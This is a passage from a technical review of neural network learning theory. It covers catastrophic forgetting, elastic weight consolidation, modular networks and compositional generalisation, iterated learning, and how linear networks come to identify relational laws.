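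Jarvis and colleagues found forgetting curves with similar shapes when they used real images. They trained a two-layer network to classify five handwritten digits, then a second set of five that shared between none and all of its digits with the first. With a specialised first task and an even second head, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity, but with an uneven second head it fell steadily as similarity increased. The experiment had only six possible levels of similarity, and they compared the shapes of the curves, not the amounts of forgetting.

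The forgetting curves come from the nonlinear teacher-student model of 2021, in which the first head is fixed, and do not follow from the linear theory. The linear model has one task and one output, and it predicts how two units divide a single mode. In a linear network with whitened inputs, and with outputs shared between tasks, the final forgetting depends only on the two correlation matrices, so specialisation does not affect it. Specialisation can matter in the teacher-student model because the first head keeps reading from particular units, and the error on the first task depends on which of them change.

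The linear model also cannot describe how units specialise in different parts of a task. A linear teacher with five hidden units and one output computes the same function as a linear teacher with one hidden unit, so its task still has a single mode. With nonlinear units, the five may detect five distinct features, and a student may match them one by one. The race explains why one of two redundant units becomes inactive, but another theory is needed to explain how several units divide up several features.

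*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) complicates the link between specialisation and the hump. It used the same kind of model, typically with twice as many hidden units in the student as in each teacher, but reports that interference peaked at intermediate similarity when the student was *not* specialised. The student learned the second task by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models that freezes the trained weights and learns a low-rank correction to them. Such a correction can alter many units together. "Unspecialised" may also mean something different in the two papers. Marchetta and colleagues describe units that have not specialised yet, while Jarvis and colleagues describe units that have learned redundant versions of the same feature. Either difference might account for the conflict. Until someone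 tests them separately, the shape of a forgetting curve is weak evidence about whether a network's units have specialised.

### Protecting the units that matter

Specialisation also affects how well a network can be protected from forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the second task:

(ξ/2) Σ Fᵢ (Wᵢ − Wᵢ*)²

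Here Wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first task, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to the task, and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes important weights hard to change but lets the others change freely as the network learns.

In Lee and colleagues' 2022 simulations, stronger penalties generally reduced forgetting, and a penalty had to be stronger to affect more similar tasks. With a penalty strength of ξ = 10,000, students learned almost the same way regardless of task similarity, except when the teachers were identical. Such a strong penalty effectively freezes the trained unit, so the student learns the second task with the spare unit.

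Lee and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation with replay, which mixes examples from the first task into training on the second. Replay worked much better when the teachers were unrelated or identical, but worse at some intermediate levels of similarity, even with one old example for every new one. At those levels, resetting the student to random weights before training on both tasks worked better on both than continuing from the trained weights. Access to the old data did not remove the conflict between reusing one unit and activating the other.

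Elastic weight consolidation needs some weights to be more important than others. Jarvis and colleagues tested it at intermediate similarity, with four penalty strengths, on students that had or had not specialised during the first task:

| Penalty ξ | Specialised student | Unspecialised student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Forgets little but does not learn the second task |
| 0.01 | Low error on both tasks | – |
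| 0.0001 | Low error on both tasks | – |
| 0.000001 | – | Forgets catastrophically |

(A dash marks a setting that the paper does not single out.) In the specialised student, the penalty holds the trained unit in place and leaves the spare one free. In the unspecialised student, both units are equally important, so the penalty either restrains both or leaves both free. The strengths are not a guide for larger networks, but the comparison suggests that the way the first task was learned, as well as a poor choice of ξ, may cause the method to fail.

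Marchetta and colleagues protected units more directly. Before the second task, they froze the hidden units that represented the first task most strongly and let LoRA change only the rest. In their teacher-student model, this greatly reduced forgetting at all stages of specialisation, while the student still learned the second task well. They saw the same qualitative behaviour in a shallow network trained on handwritten digits and in ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, trained on successive groups of classes from the CIFAR-100 image collection. Ordinary LoRA protected the first task less, and raising its rank beyond what the second task needed did not further improve performance on that task but continued to increase forgetting.

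## Why one shared network mixes rules with memorised items, and when modules help

A linear network that can solve a task either by a general rule or by memorising each item learns a mixture of the two. Only the rule's part contributes to its output on an item it has never seen, so in simple cases the output has the right sign but is too small. A separate module that receives only the features the rule needs learns the whole rule. Jarvis and colleagues derived both results in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, first presented in 2023, and concluded that a single network cannot generalise systematically on such data. That conclusion depends on a strict definition of systematic generalisation, because the memorised part shrinks towards zero as the network trains on more items.

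### Data that allow two solutions

A simple example has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. Three input units, the compositional features, encode these properties as +1 or −1, and the eight objects cover every combination. Each object also has its own identity input units, which equal r when that object is the input and 0 otherwise. Likewise, some output units encode a feature and others identify the individual object.

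Five numbers define a dataset of this type: n_x compositional inputs, n_y compositional outputs, k_x copies of the identity inputs, k_y copies of the identity outputs, and the size r. The running example has n_x = 3, n_y = 1, k_x = 3, k_y = 1 and r = 1. The compositional output is the object's colour, and each object has three identity inputs and one name.

As with the "brown cat" phrases, the network can fit the data perfectly through the colour unit, the identity units or both. Jarvis and colleagues modelled the datasets on SCAN and gSCAN, two benchmarks in which a network turns commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. In their version, an agent must find an object from its description and position. It can either work out each turn or recall a whole route.

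### A definition based on rank

The rank of a correlation matrix is the number of modes it contains, and a linear network needs at least that many independent examples to learn it. The full dataset has rank 8 because each object has its own identity units, so the network must be trained on all eight objects. The compositional inputs alone have rank 3.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding and learning a part of the dataset, with its own inputs and outputs, whose correlation matrices have lower rank than those of the whole dataset. A few examples are likely to be enough to learn that part, even though they are too few to learn the rest.

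We can work out the probability by counting. The eight patterns form four pairs of opposites, such as large red square and small blue circle, and any three patterns from different pairs are linearly independent.

- There are 56 ways to choose three objects. In 24 of them, two of the objects are opposites, so one example is redundant. The other 32, or 57%, are enough.
- There are 70 ways to choose four objects. Only the 6 choices made up of two opposite pairs fail, so 64, or 91%, are enough.
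- Five objects always include members of at least three pairs, so they are always enough.

Jarvis and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of linear networks with 50 hidden units, trained on three of the eight objects and averaged over 50 runs. Networks with only compositional features handled the other five objects correctly. When the networks had only identity units, the error on those five objects never fell. Networks with both kinds of input did not generalise well, even on the compositional outputs, although they had the same information about the rule as the networks with only compositional features.

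### The mode that joins both kinds of feature

Write N for the number of objects, k for k_x r² and k′ for k_y r², so that N = 8, k = 3 and k′ = 1 in the example. The dataset has three kinds of mode:

| What the mode links | Number of modes | Strength s | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported feature (colour) and the identity inputs to the colour output and the names | n_y | √((N + k)(N + k′))/N | 1.24 |
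| An unreported feature (size or shape) and the identity inputs to the names | n_x − n_y | √((N + k)k′)/N | 0.41 |
| Identity inputs alone to the names | N − n_x | √(kk′)/N | 0.22 |

No mode links only the colour unit to only the colour output. The identity units of the four red objects are on only when the colour is red, so they correlate with the colour unit, and the singular value decomposition puts them in the same input pattern. By squared weight, that input pattern is 8/11 colour unit and 3/11 identity units, and its output pattern is 8/9 colour and 1/9 names.

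A network that follows the mode equation therefore cannot learn the rule for colour without also memorising some associations. Jarvis and colleagues proved this. They require a systematic network to have no connection from the identity inputs to the compositional outputs, and none from the compositional inputs to the names. In a dense network, where all inputs and outputs share one hidden layer, the colour mode contributes to both connections as soon as it starts to grow. The argument holds for all nonzero values of the five parameters.

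### How much of the answer comes from the rule

The proportions are easiest to see in a network with one layer of weights, all starting at zero. A red object has colour input +1 and target +1, and a blue one has −1 and −1, so every object changes the weight from the colour unit to the colour output in the same direction. An identity unit's weight changes only when the network sees that unit's object. With eight training objects, the colour weight therefore changes eight times as fast as each identity weight. Each object has three identity units, so the colour unit supplies 8/11 of the answer and the identity units together supply 3/11.

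Suppose the network is trained on only four objects: the large red square, the large blue circle, the small blue square and the small red circle. Each feature takes both of its values twice, and no feature predicts another, so the three feature columns are orthogonal. The colour unit's weight stops at 4/7, and each training object's identity units add the remaining 3/7.

The large blue square is new to the network, so its identity units have no learned weights. Its size and shape units do not affect the colour output, which is −4/7 instead of the correct −1. The outputs for all four unseen objects have the correct sign but only 57% of the correct magnitude. A module that receives only the three compositional features has no identity units to reduce the error, so its colour weight grows to 1 and its output is exactly right for every unseen object.

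A two-layer network that starts with tiny weights reaches the same final map. Each update to its first layer is a combination of training inputs, so the map it ends with must also be built from training inputs, and only one such map fits the data. It is the map with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the four training objects and the colour output, the possible solutions compare as follows:

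| Solution | Colour weight | Each of 12 identity weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Identity only | 0 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Mixture | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0.57 |

The mixture wins because squaring makes several small weights cheaper than one large one.

### What "impossible" means

The proof shows only that the connection from the identity inputs is not zero, not how large it is. After training on all N objects, the identity inputs supply k/(N + k) of each compositional output. With k = 3, this share is 27% for three binary features and 0.3% for ten.

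A network trained on everything has nothing left to generalise to, so the more useful figure is the share of the right answer that it gives on unseen items. With m training items and orthogonal feature columns, the share is m/(m + k):

| Training items | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 57% | 25% |
| 16 | 94% | 84% | 57% |
| 64 | 98% | 96% | 84% |

Ten binary features make 1,024 combinations. A dense network with k = 3 that has seen a well-chosen 64 of them produces 96% of the correct output on the other 960, yet under the definition it falls in the same class as a network that has only memorised. A module needs only ten independent items to get every combination exactly right. The module's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer examples, and this advantage is greatest when examples are scarce or the identity signal is strong.

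The shares in the table require well-chosen training items. For any training set, however, the dense network's predictions on unseen items are exactly those of ridge regression on the compositional features, with k as the penalty on large weights. This is because the identity units fit whatever error the features leave, which adds to the sum of squared weights, and minimising that sum is the same problem as ridge regression. In one of the three-object simulations, k was 4. If the three objects are independent, the formula gives a squared error on the unseen objects that is 43% of an untrained network's, with every sign correct, so the network has learned a weakened version of the rule.

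This result depends very little on the course of learning. One-layer and two-layer networks end with the same mixture, although only the two-layer network learns the colour mode well before the others. Jarvis and colleagues also simulated four other learning rules, including Hebbian ones, which strengthen connections between units that are active together. The networks learned the same map at different speeds. The mixture results from the data and from gradient descent's tendency, when weights start near zero, to find solutions with small squared weights.

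The result depends on what training minimises. If training minimised the sum of the absolute weights, the network would learn the rule alone, because in the four-object example that sum is 1 for the rule and 16/7 for the mixture. Jarvis and colleagues name sparsity as a promising direction for this problem but did not test it.

The definition is also stricter than generalisation requires. It rules out any connection from the compositional inputs to the names, but in a linear network trained to convergence this connection does not affect the colour output. In their 2026 paper on iterated learning, Jarvis and colleagues call their 2023 definition "needlessly strict" for that setting and replace it with several weaker ones.

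### The same shrinkage in image networks

Partial memorisation also occurs in networks that receive no explicit identity units. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which behave like networks in the lazy regime. In one task, the model adds two numbers, each shown as a symbol. It trains on every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a small set of p symbols, and is tested on all the other pairs.

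A nonlinear network's features respond partly to single symbols and partly to particular pairs. Let S be the share of the representation that codes each symbol on its own, so that 1 − 2S codes the pair. If the symbols' values average zero, both overall and within the small set, the model's answer on an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4, this is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 4. It reaches 1 only when S = ½ and no feature encodes pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the effect a memorization leak and cite the linear result as a related phenomenon. The pair features play the role that the identity units played in the linear network.

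In 2024 they tested the formula on convolutional networks with pairs of handwritten digits, and on residual networks and vision transformers with pairs of photographs. The networks' answers on unseen pairs were compressed towards zero but stayed close to a straight line when plotted against the true sums. There was less compression with a larger training set, and also when the digits were placed further apart, which made the convolutional network's features respond less to pairs. The formula matched these trends but didn't predict every detail. One of the larger training sets gave more compression when the test required values outside the trained range.

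Depth can make memorisation worse in this setting. As a ReLU network with random weights gets deeper, more of its representation codes the complete combination, and in the limit of infinite depth the representation codes only that. Training only the output weights of such a network produces a look-up table. Depth has no comparable effect on the final map of the linear network.

Networks can also make worse errors than shrinkage. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features gave the correct category. In the hardest version, the training set left out so many combinations that context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. The image networks relied on that shortcut and did worse than chance on the missing combinations. The reassuring result about signs in the eight-object example therefore depends on training data in which no shortcut predicts the answer.

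### Dividing the network into modules

A network's parts can be separate without performing separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman distinguish structural modularity, meaning dense connections within groups of units, from functional modularity, which includes module specialisation. Jarvis and colleagues compared two ways of building the parts in advance.

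The output-split network has one hidden layer for the compositional outputs and another for the names, but both layers receive every input. The fully split network also divides the inputs, so one module maps compositional inputs to compositional outputs and the other maps identity inputs to names. Jarvis and colleagues proved that only the fully split network is systematic by their definition. They found that the output-split network makes some progress, because colour and names no longer share a mode, but that the identity inputs still influence the colour output.

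In the linear model, this progress does not improve the answers on unseen objects. Squared error is a sum over outputs, so once training has converged, the weights to the colour output depend only on the inputs and the colours. The colour unit supplies 8/11 of the output whether or not the hidden layer also learns names. Splitting the outputs makes the network learn colour slightly more slowly, because the colour mode has a strength of 1.24 when it includes the names and 1.17 when it does not. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the mode reaches half its final value at time 2.74 in the dense network and 2.88 in the split one.

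Whether a module helps depends on its inputs. With the four training objects above and r = 1, a module that receives no identity inputs gives the full answer on unseen objects. Adding one copy of the identity inputs lowers its output to 80% of the full answer, two copies to 67% and three to 57%. Jarvis and colleagues write that modules must be allocated perfectly. Exact systematicity does require this, but the loss from imperfect allocation is gradual.

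Separating the inputs requires knowing which ones belong to the rule, and with images this may not be known. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red in a collection of images with many Ferrari logos. The logo identifies a particular kind of object but also predicts red, so the module would learn to rely on the logo.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau and colleagues, 2019) reported that modular models of language understanding generalised much more systematically than others, but only when the modules were suitably connected. Models that had to learn the connections often learned unsuitable ones. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a method that directs each ReLU module to a suitable part of the input before training on the task. Networks prepared this way outperformed both ordinary networks and ordinary modular ones on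 a sine-wave regression task and on images composed of several smaller pictures. Without this preparation, the modular network did worse than a single network on the sine-wave task. Modules helped when they matched the structure of the task, but dividing a network into modules did not by itself produce that match.

### The three-digit test

In 2023 Jarvis and colleagues looked for the same interference in convolutional networks with ReLU activations. They placed three handwritten digits side by side to make a number from 0 to 999. The networks had 30 output units for the separate digits, ten for each position, and another 1,000 units, one for each whole number. A network can work out the digits of a number it has never seen, but it cannot learn the unit for a whole number missing from its training data.

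They trained a dense network, in which both sets of outputs shared all the convolutional layers, and a split network with two parallel streams, each with half as many filters. The results are averages over ten runs:

| | Dense network | Split network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, training images | Error falls only after the whole-number error has fallen | Error falls quickly to near zero |
| Digits, new images | As good as the split network at first, much worse later | Error stays near zero |
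| Whole numbers, training images | Low error | Error stuck at about 40% of its starting value |
| Whole numbers, new images | No generalisation | No generalisation |

Sharing layers with the whole-number task clearly made the network perform worse on digits. But after the network was split, the whole-number stream could no longer use the digit stream's features, and it could not fit even its training data in a reasonable time.

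The test matches the linear theory only loosely, although Jarvis and colleagues present it as confirmation. Both streams of the split network receive the complete image, so it is an output-split network. By the 2023 definition it should not be systematic, yet it generalised almost perfectly. In a linear network, this kind of split would also leave the final digit answers unchanged. The benefit of splitting must therefore come from something the linear theory lacks, most likely the way ReLU features adapt to the whole-number labels and become less useful for the digits.

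Later experiments weaken the case that networks need modules at all. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks generalise over tasks with a shared compositional structure simply through more data and larger models, provided the training data sufficiently cover the space of tasks. The linear formula m/(m + k) is consistent with the effect of more data, because it approaches 1 as the number of different training items grows, but it has no term for model size.

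### Learning from the previous generation

Cultural transmission may also remove memorised associations, without anyone designing modules. In iterated learning, each learner studies a language produced by the previous learner and then produces the language for the next one. Jarvis and colleagues recount an experiment in which Kirby and colleagues asked people to learn random words for moving coloured shapes and passed each person's answers on to the next. Within a few generations, one word covered everything that moved horizontally. When the experimenters removed duplicate words between generations to keep the scenes' names distinct, parts of words came to stand for individual properties, such as a prefix for blue.

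Jarvis and colleagues modelled this process in 2026 with the chains of linear networks described earlier, whose inputs are meanings and whose outputs are signals. If one network learns an amount a of a mode in its limited time, the mode's strength for the next network is d × a. A mode that one generation did not finish learning is therefore weaker, and slower to learn, for the next. The table applies the mode equation to the running example, with τ = 1, a starting strength of 0.001 and 6 time units for each generation:

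| Mode | In the original data | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Size and shape | 0.302 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Identity inputs to names only | 0.577 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

By the third generation, only the colour mode is left. Jarvis and colleagues proved that the modes linked to the compositional outputs are the strongest in every dataset of this type, so only these modes survive if each generation trains for a suitable time.

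They also proved that stopping a single network early cannot guarantee the same result. In this example, by the time the network has learned 99% of the colour mode, it has learned 13% of the size and shape modes. Widening that gap takes several generations.

Depth matters here mainly because a one-layer network cannot separate modes of equal variance. Its speed depends on the variance d, which is 1.375 for colour, size and shape alike, so it can never drop size and shape while keeping colour. It would slowly lose the modes with smaller d, which map identity inputs only to names, at about 10% per generation, while colour, size and shape would lose only 0.03%.

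The surviving language is simpler, but it can lose distinctions between objects. If the outputs encode only two of the three features, the naming units no longer single out one object after the weaker modes disappear. Each object activates its own name and the name of the object that differs from it only in the missing feature, both at a quarter of the original size, so the eight objects have only four distinct signals. The language keeps every distinction if the outputs encode all three features.

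Iterated learning simplifies the outputs but leaves the inputs unchanged. The surviving colour mode still has an input pattern of 8/11 colour unit and 3/11 identity units, so a new object still gets an answer that is too small. *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, stated that the process extracts modules that generalise systematically, which is a broader claim than the 2026 paper makes.

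A new measure divides the rank of the input-output correlation matrix by the number of distinct items that the data can express. For the full dataset in the running example, this ratio is 8/8. If the outputs gave all three features and no names, it would be 3/8. A lower ratio means that a learner needs fewer examples relative to what it can then express. Jarvis and colleagues call a network output-systematic if it relies on a part of the outputs that lowers the ratio, input-systematic if it does the same with the inputs, and fully systematic if it does both. Iterated learning achieves only output systematicity. Jarvis and colleagues also call a network weakly systematic if it becomes fully systematic as the number of compositional features goes to infinity. Dense networks are weakly systematic because k/(N + k) goes to zero.

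Evidence suggests that simpler outputs help nonlinear learners too. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023), recurrent networks and a large language model generalised more systematically after learning more compositional artificial languages. The linear model of how such languages arise is much more restricted. Each network relabels the complete dataset, so no learner has to guess from a sample. Signals are continuous numbers instead of words, and no generation can invent a new one, so the structure must already be present at the start.

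These restrictions matter for the comparison with model collapse, the decline in quality when generative models train repeatedly on their own output. The linear networks instead settle on a stable, structured language by discarding the weakest modes. Those modes are arbitrary names in this dataset, but in other data they could be rare facts worth keeping.

### Separate directions in one shared network

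A network can keep concepts apart without keeping them in different modules. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what must be true of a shared representation that supports new combinations. They consider an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear readout for each concept, such as colour or shape. Three conditions define success:

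- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some embedding exists that the readouts would classify as that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the others correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

They proved that, when each concept has two values and the readouts are trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, these conditions force every embedding to be a sum of one vector per concept. The change from one value of a concept to the other must also be at right angles to the corresponding change for any other concept. The proof covers training sets that contain just over half of all combinations, and training sets that contain a single starting combination plus, for each concept, one variant that differs from it only in that concept.

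Gradient descent on this loss is known to approach the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Stability then requires every training point to lie exactly on the margin, because otherwise a different training set would move the boundary. Changing an object from blue to red must therefore shift the embedding by the same vector whatever the object's shape. The colour readout points along that vector. A change of shape must not affect the colour readout, so it must shift the embedding at right angles to that vector. Uselis and colleagues also proved that this geometry is sufficient under the same conditions.

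In the eight-object example, inputs with identity features do not fit the geometry because they are not sums of one vector per concept. Changing an object from blue to red always changes the colour unit in the same way, but changes the identity units differently for every object. The dense network trained on four objects still classifies every object's colour correctly by the sign of its output, which corresponds to transferability. However, its output is 1 for objects in the training set and 4/7 for the others, so it fails the analogue of stability. Both impossibility results therefore concern requirements stricter than correct classification.

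They disagree about what a network needs to meet that demand. Jarvis and colleagues argue for separate modules, but in the vision result a single shared embedding is enough if its directions are separate. The embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, regardless of how many values each concept has.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing encoders come. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, and DINO models, which learn from images alone. Sums of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder, where 0 means the directions are at right angles. Readouts trained on a tenth of the combinations were more accurate on unseen ones when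 the encoder was closer to the additive form.

Varied training data seem to push encoders in this direction. In an earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis and colleagues found that training on a greater variety of combinations improved generalisation, while adding more images of the same combinations was not enough. Wider coverage also led the models to represent concepts as additive parts. The link between additive embeddings and accuracy across existing encoders is still only a correlation, and these encoders also differ in training data and size. The proof also assumes a fixed encoder with readouts retrained on different sets of combinations, but in practice the encoder is trained once, on a single dataset.

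## When untrained combinations of learned relations become available

A network can learn every fact in its training set and still fail when it has to combine two of them. The facts may not determine the answer, in which case more training on them cannot help, or they may determine it and the network only needs more training time. Both failures give the same low test score, but *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) shows how to tell them apart in linear networks that learn relations between things. Rydel's criterion concerns which examples a rule needs, whereas the rank-based definition in the previous section concerned how many.

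### Relations as displacements

Suppose a network learns the layout of a town from facts such as "one block east of the bank is the café". It gives each entity a position p, which is a list of 16 numbers, and each relation a displacement r, which is another such list. Every fact about "east" uses the same displacement. If relation r leads from a to b, training reduces the squared length of the error

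p_a + r − p_b

Let x be a step east, y a step north and z the diagonal step north-east. In the town, r_z = r_x + r_y. Nothing in the network enforces this law, and the relations' names give it no information, so it has to learn the law from the facts. The facts fix only differences between positions, so the whole map could shift without contradicting them. Rydel prevents this with anchors, which are penalties that pull a few entities towards fixed coordinates.

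This is a standard linear network. Each fact is an input with +1 for the starting entity, +1 for the relation and −1 for the destination, and its target is zero. A one-layer network stores the positions and displacements directly in its weights.

### Which facts settle a law

Take three facts that the network fits exactly:

- bank + r_x = café
- café + r_y = museum
- bank + r_z = museum

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels the building terms and leaves r_x + r_y − r_z = 0. Every network that fits these facts therefore satisfies the law and can apply it to untrained diagonals between other buildings whose positions it has learned.

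If the third fact is instead "park + r_z = station", and the network has an anchor for the park but no other information about the station, then the station's position and r_z can both change by the same amount while every fact still holds. Almost every such change breaks the law. The network has been trained on all three relations, but the facts do not determine how they combine.

Rydel calls a law identifiable if every exact fit to the training data obeys it. If at least one exact fit obeys the law, the law is identifiable exactly when r_x + r_y − r_z is a sum of multiples of the training constraints, as in the first example. If it is not such a sum, part of the expression is orthogonal to all the constraints. Changing that fit's weights along this part keeps every training error at zero but violates the law.

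The measure ρ is the length of this outside part divided by the length of the whole expression. In the park example it is 1/√6, or 0.41. With n separate pairs like the park and the station, and everything else determined, it is 1/√(3(n + 1)). A hundred such pairs would reduce ρ to 0.06 but leave r_z undetermined, because the same shift could apply to r_z and all hundred destinations. Adding one diagonal between the ends of a known east-then-north path brings ρ to zero.

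### How long a settled law takes to learn

In a one-layer network, each displacement changes in proportion to the errors of the facts that use it. For the bank, the café and the museum, adding the errors of the x-fact and the y-fact and subtracting that of the z-fact cancels the positions. The law's error therefore shrinks in proportion to its size, at a rate of η per epoch, where η is the learning rate for each fact and an epoch is one pass through the data. Showing each fact five times per epoch makes the error shrink five times as fast, and so does having five separate triangles of this kind.

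When some triangles are incomplete, the positions no longer cancel so neatly. The law's error is then a sum of exponentials:

error(t) = Σ cₖ e^(−dₖt/τ)

Each term belongs to one pattern of entities and relations along which the training inputs vary independently. The variance dₖ along that pattern sets how fast the term decays, as in the one-layer formula for a single mode, and cₖ is the part of the law's starting error that lies along the pattern. A law that depends on patterns with small variances takes longer to learn. The terms can have opposite signs, so the error may grow at first. For example, 0.5e^(−0.1t) − 0.4e^(−t) rises from 0.10 to 0.36 before it falls.

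Patterns with zero variance are the free directions, and a one-layer network never changes its weights along them. In the park example, if the weights start near zero, r_z ends at minus half the park's position, which is unrelated to east or north.

Deeper networks store the positions and displacements as a product of two or three matrices. Depth does not change which laws are identifiable, because the product can represent the same positions and displacements. But depth generally couples the patterns, and the exact solutions from earlier sections do not apply, because these worlds have neither whitened inputs nor aligned starting weights. Rydel therefore integrates the gradient flow equations numerically from the network's starting weights.

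In a deeper network, training can also change values that the data don't constrain. Suppose a network stores two numbers that both start at 2, and only the first has a target, which is 1. A one-layer network leaves the second at 2. A two-layer network may store each number as the product of its own weight, which is 1, and a shared weight, which is 2. Correcting the first number also lowers the shared weight, so the second number starts to fall. Depth can thus affect which solution the network learns when several fit the training data.

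### One new fact can release many answers

Rydel tested the theory on 200 artificial worlds at each of three depths. To answer a question such as "what is diagonal from a?", the network adds r_z to the position of a. The answer counts as correct if the right entity is the nearest to the resulting position.

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to learn a law, fastest to slowest of 16 laws (epochs) | 4,000–21,438 | 1,025–2,062 | 1,125–1,400 |
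| Unseen diagonals correct, 2,000 epochs after a linking fact | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, without the linking fact | 10.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Comparisons between two maps correct, out of 80, 30,000 epochs after a linking fact | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| The same, without the linking fact | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Linked worlds that lost an old fact, out of 200 | 162 | 170 | 136 |

In the first experiment, all 16 laws were identifiable, but their grids differed in size and in how often each fact appeared. The slowest law took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest in one-layer networks, twice as long in two-layer networks and 1.2 times as long in three-layer networks. Rydel chose the grids to separate the learning times, so these ratios are not typical. At every depth, at least 98.8% of the predicted learning times fell within 25 epochs of the observed ones.

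For two and three layers, the prediction is a simulation of training, averaged over the order of the facts. Its accuracy shows that the random order and the finite step size hardly matter, but the prediction gives no simple rule for which law a deep network will learn first.

The second experiment used the situation of the park and the station, with four separate pairs, so that ρ was 0.26. Rydel trained the networks, then added one diagonal linking the ends of a known path. Copies that continued training on the old facts hardly changed. The linked one-layer networks failed in both ways, one after the other. Before the link, no amount of training would have determined the law. Their 77.4% after the link reflects slow learning, because every linked world eventually passed 90%.

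In the third experiment, the networks learned two three-by-three grids with different entities but the same relations. Only the first grid had anchors, so the second could shift as a whole. One fact linking the grids removed this single free direction, and with it the uncertainty about the other 80 pairs between them. The median time to reach 72 correct answers was 24,082 epochs with one layer, 3,771 with two and 2,250 with three.

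The network revisited the link in every epoch, so "one fact" does not mean one exposure. Each question also included the number of east and north steps between the two entities, so the experiment tested whether the network could apply displacements across the grids, not whether it could find a path. Rydel relates the sudden gain to experiments in which people who had learned two structures separately could connect them after very little linking information.

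### Forgetting while the map moves

The new link also disrupted old knowledge. In most linked worlds, the network lost at least one of the 24 original east and north facts at some point, while no network in an unlinked world lost any. The median loss in affected worlds was one or two facts, but one three-layer network lost 14. Of the 468 affected networks, 467 recovered every fact. The other, a one-layer network, had not done so after 40,000 epochs. Rydel's equations predicted losses in 162, 171 and 135 worlds, almost exactly the observed numbers.

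A learned fact can fail temporarily while a network learns a new one. Suppose a hotel is at 0 on a line and a cinema is one step further on, at 1. A new link then requires the hotel to be at 10. In a one-layer network, training on the link moves the hotel directly, and the cinema follows only because the old fact ties it to the hotel. With the displacements and the first map held fixed, at time 0.86/η the hotel has reached 4.5 and the cinema only 2.8. The point one step on from the hotel is then 5.5, which is closer to the hotel than to the cinema, so the network gets the old fact wrong. Eventually the hotel and cinema settle at 10 and 11, and both facts are correct.

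The system both generalises and forgets because the second map has to change. The earlier formula for forgetting does not apply here, because it assumes that new data replace the old and gives the loss at the end of training. In this case, every epoch included the old facts, which were consistent with the new one. Replaying old examples therefore did not prevent the forgetting, although it presumably helped the facts recover.

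A link does not always cause facts to be lost. Rydel checked 30 worlds at each depth from the second experiment and found no lost facts, even though the link there also made many new answers available.

### Progress on a new combination can reverse

An answer that the data determine can also improve, get worse and improve again during training. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) call this pattern swing-by in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. Their network has to reproduce its input, which contains one number per concept. Each group of training examples contains only one of the concepts, and the test input combines them.

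Suppose the strong concept has size 3 and the weak one size 1. Half the training inputs lie close to (3, 0) and half close to (0, 1), and the test input is (3, 1). The variances are then 9/2 = 4.5 and 1/2 = 0.5. In a one-layer network with small starting weights, each output approaches its target at its own rate, without reversing.

The two-layer model uses the same weights in both layers, so its map is W = UUᵀ. The entries w₁₁ and w₂₂ carry each concept to its own output, and w₁₂ couples the two concepts. From a small start, these entries grow at rates of 2d₁, 2d₂ and d₁ + d₂, which are 9, 1 and 5 here. The coupling follows

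τ dw₁₂/dt = w₁₂[d₁ + d₂ − ½(3d₁ + d₂)w₁₁ − ½(d₁ + 3d₂)w₂₂]

The bracket starts near 5 but falls to −2 once the network has learned the strong concept, so the coupling grows and then decays. Braun and colleagues had described a similar wrong coupling, but the new result is its effect on an untrained combination. For the input (3, 1), the weak concept's output is 3w₁₂ + w₂₂. A positive coupling raises this output towards its target of 1, so the network seems to be generalising. For the training input (3, 0), the same contribution is an error, and training removes it. The output for (3, 1) then falls back until w₂₂ has had time to grow.

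These are the values for τ = 1 when w₁₁ and w₂₂ start at 0.01 and w₁₂ at 0.005:

| Time | Strong concept's output (target 3) | Weak concept's output (target 1) | Squared error on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.14 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

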